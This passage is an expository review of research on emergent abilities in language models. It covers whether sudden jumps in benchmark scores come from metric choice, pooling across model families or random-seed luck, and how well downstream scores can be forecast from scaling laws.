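Schaeffer and colleagues could not test other families' models directly, so their second test used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if emergence belongs to a task and a model family, it should appear under every reasonable metric. But when they measured it by breakthroughness, possible emergence appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-made classification of the tasks, which they also used, emergence appeared under four metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of cases.

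These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. If most tasks used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, most emergent tasks would use them too, whatever the cause. Many of the other metrics have names such as "gender minority bias score" and "targets reached", which suggest that contributors wrote each for a single task. A metric used on only one or two tasks had little chance to show emergence.

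Berti and colleagues also criticise the cut-off. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a combination of task, metric and family as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. A family scoring 5%, 6%, 5% and 90% has a breakthroughness of 85, so it would be excluded. Berti and colleagues would also accept values between 20 and 100. A lower cut-off might add some metrics to the list of five, but the hand-made classification, which does not depend on the cut-off, points to the same two metrics.

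Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of the jumps are flukes. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Multiplying these gives roughly 90,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million. Among that many curves, a few would jump by chance. The real number of combinations is smaller because no task used all the metrics, but a catalogue compiled by searching for jumps will still include some that occurred by chance.

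The most direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. But according to Berti and colleagues, the test covered only three tasks, and accuracy had not jumped on one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs.

### Jumps made on purpose in vision networks

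If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on image tasks because they knew of no abrupt transitions in vision models. They trained three kinds of network in a range of sizes and scored each kind in two ways.

| Network and task | Score that changes smoothly | Score that jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it | Average squared error of the rebuilt image | Share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off |
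| Transformers (the design behind most language models) that classify handwritten characters | Accuracy on single images | Share of sequences with every image right |
| Convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits | Accuracy on single images | Share of groups with every image right |

In each case, the harsher score made a gradual improvement look sudden. With the autoencoders, this happened only for particular cut-offs, and with the digits, the effect was clearest on graphs with few network sizes.

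Because the researchers changed only the metric and held the networks fixed, this experiment proves that a scoring rule alone can produce a curve like the published ones. It cannot show that the scoring rule did so in any particular language model. Whether it did depends on how that model's loss changes on each task.

### What Wei and colleagues had already measured

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They tested the idea on six BIG-bench tasks that were emergent for LaMDA. The model writes an answer on three of the tasks and picks one from a list on the other three. For each task, they compared the ordinary score with the *cross-entropy loss*, the pretraining loss formula applied to the correct answers.

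On all six tasks, the loss improved even among models of up to about 27 billion parameters that scored near chance on accuracy. This at least partly supports Schaeffer and colleagues' first premise, and it shows that a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that nothing is changing.

On the three written tasks, though, the loss curves bent at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics, Wei points to a task on converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the bend is large and would have been hard to predict. Cross-entropy has no threshold and does not require every token to be right, so the p^L argument cannot explain these bends.

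However, the bend may simply be due to more training data, since it comes at about the point where the amount of training text more than doubles. The LaMDA models with between 1.1 and 29 billion parameters were trained on 132 to 142 billion tokens each, and the next larger model, with 69 billion parameters, was trained on 292 billion.

Wei and colleagues' results on the multiple-choice tasks complicate the case for continuous metrics. As models grew, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options could move together, and they separated only around the size where accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Loss can then improve without the model getting better at telling right from wrong. For example, two models could both guess at random on two-option questions and still have different losses.

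| Model | Probability on its chosen option | Accuracy | Loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident guesser | 0.99 | 50% | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| Cautious guesser | 0.60 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The cautious guesser has a much better loss and Brier score, even though it is no better at picking the right answer. LaMDA's smooth improvement on the Brier score could therefore partly come from the smaller models becoming less overconfident with scale, followed by a real gain in ability in the larger ones. A continuous metric can hide a real jump in ability this way, as well as remove a jump that the scoring rule created.

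### Jumps that remain with partial credit

Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with written answers using every metric that BIG-bench provided for them. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words and phrases that match a reference answer, and BLEURT, which also gives partial credit. The jump appeared under every metric, so they concluded that exact match does not fully explain it. Berti and colleagues list arithmetic, the periodic table, phonetic transcription and French-to-English translation among the tasks where performance jumps under partial-credit scoring.

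Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer to this, because a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so the score is zero if no four-word sequence matches. Even a perfect copy of the three-word sentence "hello there general" gets zero. In their simulations, ROUGE also fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. A jump in BLEU or ROUGE is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the model. This answer does not cover BLEURT or the bend in cross-entropy on the phonetic task.

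Tasks with a single-step answer are also hard to explain with the original argument. Wei and colleagues pointed out that many emergent abilities, including Word in Context and MMLU, involve choosing from a list, so small errors can't accumulate over a long answer. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows discontinuities with one-step predictions and continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues describe later experiments by Du and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues that support this.

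*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) shows that on its retrieval problem, a transformer, which processes text through a stack of layers, needs at least a certain number of layers to solve a given level of difficulty. A shallower model lacks the ability whatever the metric, so not every emergent ability is a mirage. This is consistent with the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities and claims only that some of the reported ones are products of the analysis. The retrieval problem was also designed for study, and its limit is no longer unpredictable once someone has worked it out in advance.

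### Whether smooth means predictable

Two of the paper's authors went further in public. Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". These statements combine the claim that some measure of the outputs improves smoothly with the claim that someone with only the smaller models could have predicted when the larger one would become useful. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good for GPT-3's arithmetic. The experiments did not test the second, since they rescored existing models and did not forecast a larger model's accuracy.

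Wei argues that the second claim is the one that matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a near miss like 37 doesn't help. He thinks a smoother metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match accuracy, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could, and his own cross-entropy results had not allowed him to. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that the paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

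In principle, a forecaster could use the formula to predict accuracy by measuring p on small models, extending its curve to a larger one and raising the result to the power L. But when answers are long, small errors in p become large errors in accuracy. For an answer of 50 tokens, exact match is 8% if p is 0.95, 22% if p is 0.97 and 60% if p is 0.99. Even a very accurate forecast of p could therefore leave open whether the model will usually fail or usually succeed.

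For many real tasks, L is unknown. A long chain of reasoning has many steps that must all be right, and Windows on Theory points out that nobody may know how to divide the task into those steps until a model has solved it. Without knowing the steps, researchers have nothing to measure in the small models. The blog concludes that one could predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it would solve with ten times the compute.

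For multiple-choice tests, some of the same researchers later found that continuous metrics are not enough to make performance predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through five model families. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, as a multiple-choice score requires, that share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score barely changed the share, and switching to accuracy lowered it further.

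Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probability that the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.6, it answers wrongly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right one. These differences do not cancel out over many questions, so a forecast of accuracy would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question as well as the right one.

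## Why results differ between models and training runs

A typical curve shows one model family with a single training run at each size, so its shape may depend on the choice of family and on chance during training, as well as on the scoring rule. Researchers have studied the effect of family by pooling the scores of many models, and the effect of chance by repeating the same training run many times.

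### Thousands of models on one curve

The AI company Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tested openly available models on a fixed set of benchmarks. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) looked for sudden jumps in the leaderboard scores of 1,186 models with 10 million to 180 billion parameters. A 2025 paper by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues summarise, extended this work to 4,569 more models, tested on six harder benchmarks.

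Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Many of the curves were wavy, and scores improved reliably with size only up to around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Above that, the effect of size became unpredictable, and scores fell on three of the harder benchmarks. They call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

Among the six easier benchmarks in the 2024 paper, scores rose in a nearly straight line on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. TruthfulQA scores fell among the smallest models, rose among mid-sized ones, and were lower for the largest models than for the smallest. Sun and colleagues say that none of the curves starts with a flat stage, and they take this as evidence against sudden emergence. But the MMLU curve does start with one, since they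 report that its scores did not rise until about 1.3 billion parameters.

For each benchmark, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(score) = smooth curve in log(parameters) + adjustment for architecture

The architecture is the network design, such as Llama or GPT-2. The software fits the smooth curve to the data. A curve fitted this way is always continuous, so its continuity is not a finding, and a jump could appear only as a steep stretch. Taking the logarithm of the score also makes late gains look smaller on tests like GSM8K, where guessing earns almost nothing, just as the logarithmic axis does on the graph of GPT-3's arithmetic.

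### How pooling hides a jump

A more serious problem is that the equation fits one curve to all the families. The table shows invented scores for four families on a four-option test. Each family's score jumps directly from chance to 65%, but at a different model size.

| Family | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B | 256B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 25% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Q | 25% | 25% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
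| R | 25% | 25% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| S | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| Average | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% |

The average rises by ten points at each step, although no family improves gradually. Adjusting for architecture does not solve this, because it moves a family's curve up or down, while these families differ in where along the horizontal axis they jump. Sun and colleagues fitted separate curves for base models, instruction-tuned models and models with other kinds of training, but each group still mixes many families. A better test would fit a separate threshold for each family and measure how steeply each one rises.

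Model families can have different thresholds, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic, so a curve pooled across families should be smooth whether or not abilities appear suddenly within each one. A smooth pooled curve is better evidence against a universal threshold, because if every model gained some ability at 10 billion parameters, the curve should be steep there.

Pooling can also produce waves that appear in no single family's curve. For example, if most 13-billion-parameter models on the leaderboard were older than the 7-billion ones and trained on less text, the pooled curve could dip between those sizes even while every family improved steadily. Adjusting for architecture would only partly correct this, because developers train the same architecture on very different data. Mixing base and tuned models could have a similar effect, since Sun and colleagues found significant differences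 between the two groups on all six benchmarks.

### What the leaderboard's models have in common

Leaderboard entries are also far from independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the second version of the leaderboard had 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025, but only 64 architectures, an average of about 71 models each. In the 2024 sample, 54% of the models used the Llama architecture and 63% were fine-tuned. A fifth of the sample, more than 200 models, had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters. Because these models are so close in size, they are probably variants of a few base models.

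Two hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model all inherit what it learned in a single pretraining run, so they provide plenty of evidence about fine-tuning but little more about the effect of size than the base model alone. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 1,186, and the uncertainty about the curve is probably larger than the fitted bands show.

Data on large models is even scarcer. Only about 2% of the 2024 sample, or two dozen models, had 35 to 80 billion parameters. This shortage may partly explain the unpredictability that Sun and colleagues report among large models.

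The leaderboard also had few closed models, although the original catalogue of emergent abilities was based on closed model families. Sun and colleagues argue that adding a few such models would hardly change their overall statistics. That is probably true, but it also means their method would not detect jumps in those few models.

### Hundreds of runs of the same recipe

Even within one family, two models trained in the same way will differ, because training starts from random parameter values and usually processes the text in random order. A number called the *random seed* determines both, so researchers can repeat a run and change only the seed.

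Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on 40, writing the digits in reverse order with markers for their positions. They trained 250 models of each size for counting and 200 of each size for addition, and varied the number of layers and their width separately.

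At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly could not. The choice of random seed could therefore change the scaling curve. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave the most abrupt of the 250 curves on the counting task, and seed 205 gave the one closest to a straight line.

These two seeds were picked because they were extreme. A seed number also doesn't mean the same thing at different sizes, because a larger network needs a different set of starting values. The curve for seed 93 is therefore a series of independent draws, one at each size, and so is any curve made by training one model per size.

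As an invented example, suppose that successful training runs score 90, failed runs score 5, and larger models succeed more often. A gradual rise in the success rate can then appear as a jump in scores.

| Model | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 20% | 22 | 5 |
| Second | 40% | 39 | 5 |
| Third | 60% | 56 | 90 |
| Largest | 80% | 73 | 90 |

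The mean score rises by 17 points at each step, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 between the second and third models. A developer who trains each size once has about a 54% chance of seeing a single jump and no drops, and that jump could come at the second, third or fourth model. The score has a 39% chance of falling at least once as the models grow, and an 8% chance of being the same for all four.

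The jump is real in this example because every model either has the ability or lacks it, but the probability of having it changes gradually. Two developers with identical methods could find different thresholds, so luck may account for some of the disagreement between published model families. Separating luck from the families' differences in data and design requires repeated training runs.

If luck often caused scores to jump, many curves should also show drops. Zhao and colleagues point out that scores on some BIG-bench tasks do rise and fall irregularly with model size.

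The real addition results resembled the invented ones. The most common accuracy jumped at a particular size, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also grew gradually, except between two and three layers, where both rose abruptly.

### A minimum size, and scores that fall

That exception shows that luck does not explain everything. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the network had three layers. In a separate set of six-layer models, they appeared suddenly once each layer had two *attention heads* (units that work in parallel). On the counting task, one-layer models of any width failed on the longer sequences, despite near-perfect scores at the trained length.

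The ability thus requires a minimum model size, as the original idea of emergence suggests, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who trained one model per size would probably see failures just above the minimum and conclude that those models were too small. The word "absent" in the definition of emergence can mislead in the same way, because one failed run does not show that a model of that size cannot learn the task.

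Changes in the success rate can also make larger models look worse. When the team widened four-layer networks on the counting task, mean accuracy fell before rising again. But mean accuracy kept improving among runs that reached at least 50%, so the dip came from a smaller share of runs succeeding.

### Whether the scoring rule makes the clusters

These results were scored by exact match, which turns modest differences in per-digit accuracy into large differences in score when answers are long, so the scoring rule could have produced the clusters. If an answer has 40 digits and errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy per digit scores about 1%, while a model with 99% accuracy scores about 67%.

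Zhao and colleagues checked this by rescoring the models with a continuous metric. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all answers. They used the worst token because errors were rare, and an average over every token would have hidden them. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs did too, but less clearly, with the failures spread over a wide range of losses.

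Loss on the worst-predicted token is a strict measure, but it has no cut-off between right and wrong, so the result is good evidence that these runs differ by more than the scoring rule can explain. A continuous metric also helps forecasters less if the loss itself falls into two clusters, because a smooth trend fitted to one run per model size can badly mispredict the next run.

### Repeated runs with real language models

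Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team started with two existing models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. The main comparison used 80 different sets of random values.

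The results for the smaller model depended on the mixture:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%.
- With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

Guessing would score 25%, so a score near zero means that the model did not produce valid answer letters. The gap between the clusters therefore mostly reflects whether a model learned the answer format. Only scores above 25% suggest that a model had also recovered some of its knowledge.

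The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU. A statistical test on the 10% mixture rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001), whereas the ordinary training loss had one smooth peak. This rules out the cut-off in accuracy as the only cause. The result is still consistent with the models learning to answer with a letter, because a model that has not learned this will also have a high loss on the correct letter.

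At the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had no failed cluster, which the team attributes to the model's size. But it went through the training data five times and the smaller model only twice, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. Both models had also learned to answer such questions before the researchers damaged them, and relearning a skill with most of the network intact may depend on luck in a different way from learning it during pretraining.

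A grammar experiment avoids this last problem because the team trained its models from scratch, again with 80 seeds per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, and the test used only sentences for which the two rules produce different questions.

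With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. A developer who trained one model of each size would usually see a jump from 70% to 100%, and occasionally a drop to 0%. The networks and the artificial English were both very small, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens in models trained on the web.

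### Repeating the whole of pretraining

Better evidence comes from the few groups that have pretrained full language models more than once. Average loss barely changes between their runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 for models with 300 million parameters, based on five runs for each source of randomness. Changing only the starting values or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

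Task scores can vary between training runs even when the average loss is stable. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The table gives some of the final scores.

| Benchmark | Questions | Guessing | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation (points) |
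| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag, continuing a passage | 10,042 | 25% | 70.1% | 0.1 |
| ARC Challenge, science questions | 1,165 | 25% | 39.7% | 0.9 |
| COPA, cause and effect | 100 | 50% | 78.8% | 2.0 |
| HumanEval, writing short programs | 164 | 0% | 11.9% | 1.8 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 1,319 | 0% | 4.1% | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.5 |

None of these benchmarks shows a division like the one in the small-model experiments. If nine runs had scored the same and the tenth had scored 20 points higher, the standard deviation would be about 6 points. But ten runs could still miss a rare success. If each run had a 5% chance of learning a skill, all ten would fail to learn it about 60% of the time.

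The MMLU result is the most relevant to emergence but the least informative, because all the models still scored at chance level. Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens on both accuracy and a continuous metric. They trained this model only once, so it is unknown whether the score would have jumped earlier, later or not at all with another seed.

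The ten smaller models had learned some of the answers. When Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters A to D, the average score was 37.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This suggests that the answer format caused much of the difficulty for fully pretrained models too, as it did for Qwen2.5.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, covered more sizes, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. The two exceptions were runs of the largest model in which the training loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. Those failures are unlike the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, since the ordinary training loss gave them away.

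Models with nearly the same score often got different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that different runs gave to the same questions, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was about 0.5. On four harder tests, including ARC Challenge, every model scored at chance, so the study could not show whether luck matters when those abilities first appear.

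*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, whereas other work has found benchmark scores to be stable. Much of the variation remained when the order of the data was fixed. HellaSwag was one of the few stable benchmarks, and Madaan and colleagues also found it stable. The studies may disagree partly about what counts as a large difference. Two points matter a great deal when comparing two network designs, which was the purpose of *Physics of Language Models*, but are tiny compared with most jumps reported as emergent.

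Averages over several benchmarks can also look steadier from run to run than scores on individual tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the baseline model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. On a separate grammar benchmark, the same three runs differed by 1.6 points, which was enough to change whether the method under study seemed to help or harm.

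Some researchers save money by repeating only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of the last 10% of training for a 1.6-billion-parameter model, each on different text. The MMLU scores were 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3%. But the runs shared the first 90% of training, and by then the model may already have passed the point where MMLU scores rise. If so, any luck in reaching that point would have been the same for all three.

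None of these studies repeats full pretraining on both sides of a jump in performance. Doing so with Madaan's 13-billion-parameter model would require training it perhaps ten times past 800 billion tokens and checking whether every run improves at the same point in training. By the usual formula, each run would need about 6.2 × 10²² FLOPs to reach 800 billion tokens, so ten runs would use roughly twice as much compute as training GPT-3 did.

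## How well benchmark scores can be extrapolated

Whether an ability counts as emergent depends partly on how well researchers can forecast scores from smaller models. Researchers have worked on three forecasting problems, which differ greatly in difficulty:

- filling gaps, where related models and tasks already have known scores;
- extrapolating to a larger model that the developer builds in the same way as the smaller ones;
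- forecasting models that developers build with new methods.

### Filling gaps in the BIG-bench records

In 2023, Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 BIG-bench scores from 51 models on 313 tasks and subtasks. They hid a random tenth of the scores at a time and trained several programs on the rest to predict the hidden scores from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

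A small neural network predicted scores as well as any other method, with a typical error of 5 percentage points and an R² of 0.95. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average score every time.

Some BIG-bench tasks are much easier than others, which makes an R² as high as 0.95 easier to reach. A formula that adds one adjustment for the model and one for the task to the overall average reaches an R² of 0.71. Within single tasks, the correlation between the network's predictions and the real scores averaged 0.82.

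Hiding scores at random also makes the test easy. When the network predicted a model's score with two examples in the prompt, its training data usually included the same model's scores on the same task with one and three examples. It did almost as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent (R² 0.94) as on the others (0.95). Modified arithmetic, a standard example of emergence, was one of the tasks it predicted best. Ye and colleagues suspect that the training data included the same jump for other models or other prompts.

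They then made the test harder by hiding larger blocks of scores.

| Scores hidden from the network | R² | Typical error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random individual scores | 0.95 | 5 |
| One model on one task, with any number of examples | 0.93 | 6 |
| A whole family on one task | 0.89 | 7 |
| A group of families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 8 |
| The largest GPT-3 model on every task | 0.70 | 13 |
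| The largest PaLM model on every task | 0.15 | 27 |

When the network's training data included no results for a model family on a task, it often predicted scores that were too high, and sometimes predicted a jump that never happened.

The GPT-3 and PaLM rows involve extrapolating to a larger model. GPT-3 was the easier case, probably because the records still contained larger Gopher and PaLM models. Nothing in the records was close in size to the largest PaLM, and the network's predictions for it were little better than a constant guess. Giving the network a tenth of that model's own scores raised R² from 0.15 to 0.68. This helps developers do less testing on a model they have already built, but it doesn't help them predict what a model will be able to do before they build it.

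### From the right answer's probability to accuracy

On multiple-choice tests, accuracy correlates much less closely with training compute than the log-probability of the correct answer does. In a 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation from log-probability to accuracy step by step and found where the correlation weakens.

1. The model gives the correct option a probability, out of all the text it could have written. The logarithm of this probability rises fairly steadily with compute.
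2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself. This keeps the models in the same order, so a correlation based on ranks does not change.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. The result now depends on the wrong options too, and the correlation with compute drops.
4. The model earns the point if the correct option has the largest share. A share above one half guarantees this. Below one half, the result depends on how the wrong options divide the remainder.

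The invented numbers below show what can happen on a single question with two options.

| Model | Probability of right option | Probability of wrong option | Right option's share | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | correct |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40% | wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 57% | correct |

The probability of the right option grows from each model to the next, and someone with only the first two models could reasonably expect it to keep growing. The answer changes from right to wrong and back again because the wrong option also becomes more probable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two probabilities tend to rise together with compute on several benchmarks. One plausible reason is that a larger model is better at predicting the kind of text that belongs in an answer, including a wrong one.

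They left open whether anyone could forecast the wrong options well enough to calculate accuracy from them.

The evidence is broad, covering twelve benchmarks and five model families of up to 13 billion parameters, but it consists of correlations rather than forecasts. A score can be very easy to predict even if it has no correlation with compute, as when every model in a family gets a question right.

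### Tasks that follow no simple law

Many forecasters start from the loss on some held-out text instead, and look for a simple relationship between that loss and the benchmark score, such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

If this holds, a forecaster can estimate a, b and c from a handful of small models and extend the curve to the lower loss of a larger model.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often it holds by going back to an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

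- scores that got worse as the loss improved;
- scores that changed direction;
- scores that scattered widely around a trend;
- scores with no trend;
- "breakthrough" scores, which followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

Only the breakthrough group resembles emergence, so the 61% is not the share of tasks that are emergent. The 39% depends partly on judgement, because the paper gives no numerical cut-off for what counts as a predictable curve.

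Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the test. Lourie and colleagues compared the same benchmarks across two studies that had some training corpora in common. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean scaling law in the other. The studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss. The other study's models covered a wider range of losses and showed a trend. Lourie and colleagues left out a third benchmark, about social situations, because a version of the testing software had the wrong answer key.

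The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the held-out text used to measure loss. Models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag when their scores were plotted against loss on C4. When the scores were plotted against loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do far better at a given loss. This is probably because C4 models predict code badly, which raises their loss without harming their ability to continue an English passage. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, switching the held-out text reversed which corpus looked better.

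Loss is therefore a useful guide to ability among models trained on the same data, but a much less reliable one across different data.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute, with the formula

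−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here C is compute, A and α are positive constants fitted for each benchmark, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. For example, 40% accuracy on a test with four options per question becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

Suppose Q is 20% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 40% at 10²¹. These two points determine the whole curve:

| Compute (FLOPs) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
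| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q | 0.7% | 6% | 20% | 40% | 59% | 74% |

The curve starts almost flat, steepens and then levels off, but its formula has only two constants. An ability that seems to appear suddenly on a graph could therefore still be predictable.

In practice, the forecast is most fragile in the flat part. Suppose a forecaster has only the two smallest models, and the test is too short to measure the smaller one exactly. If its score is measured at 0.3% instead of 0.7%, the forecast for 10²³ FLOPs rises from 74% to 85%. If it is measured at 1%, the forecast falls to 67%. If the model gets no questions right, the logarithm of its score is undefined and the forecast can't be calculated.

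Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on the science questions of SciQ (0.5 points) and largest on the school maths problems of GSM8K (5.6 points). A more flexible formula with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points.

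They also compared this with the usual two-stage method, which predicts the loss on the correct answer from compute and then predicts accuracy from that loss. The two-stage forecasts were off by more than 4 points on average, and the direct ones by 1.5. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which carry over into the second stage and grow there.

These forecasts are good, but they do not show that emergent abilities are predictable. The team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore works only after an ability has begun to appear. The researchers acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task.

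The forecasts also covered a fairly short distance. The gaps in compute between the two largest PaLM, GPT-3 and Gopher models were all wider.

The Apple team's results and Lourie's 39% conflict less than they seem to. The Apple team chose twelve popular benchmarks, kept the network design and data fixed, and used the same number of training tokens per parameter in its main forecasts. Lourie's 46 tasks were more varied and included some from BIG-bench. When the Apple team trained models on C4 alone, performance on code and maths stayed at chance, so even the team's law holds only for a particular mixture of data.

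Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI made a longer forecast for GPT-4, using models trained with 1,000 times less compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could fall with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

Forecasters can also use a neural network instead of one formula for every task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to recognise patterns in how scores develop during training. Its inputs are the accuracies so far and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. These individual probabilities contain information that is lost in the average loss.

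The network learned from 144 training runs, which covered models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training corpora. In the test, it was given the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and predicted the remaining 80%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which fit an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The logistic laws had an advantage because they were given the true future loss.

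The test runs included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a partly different architecture. The forecasting network again had lower errors than the logistic laws. It also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time.

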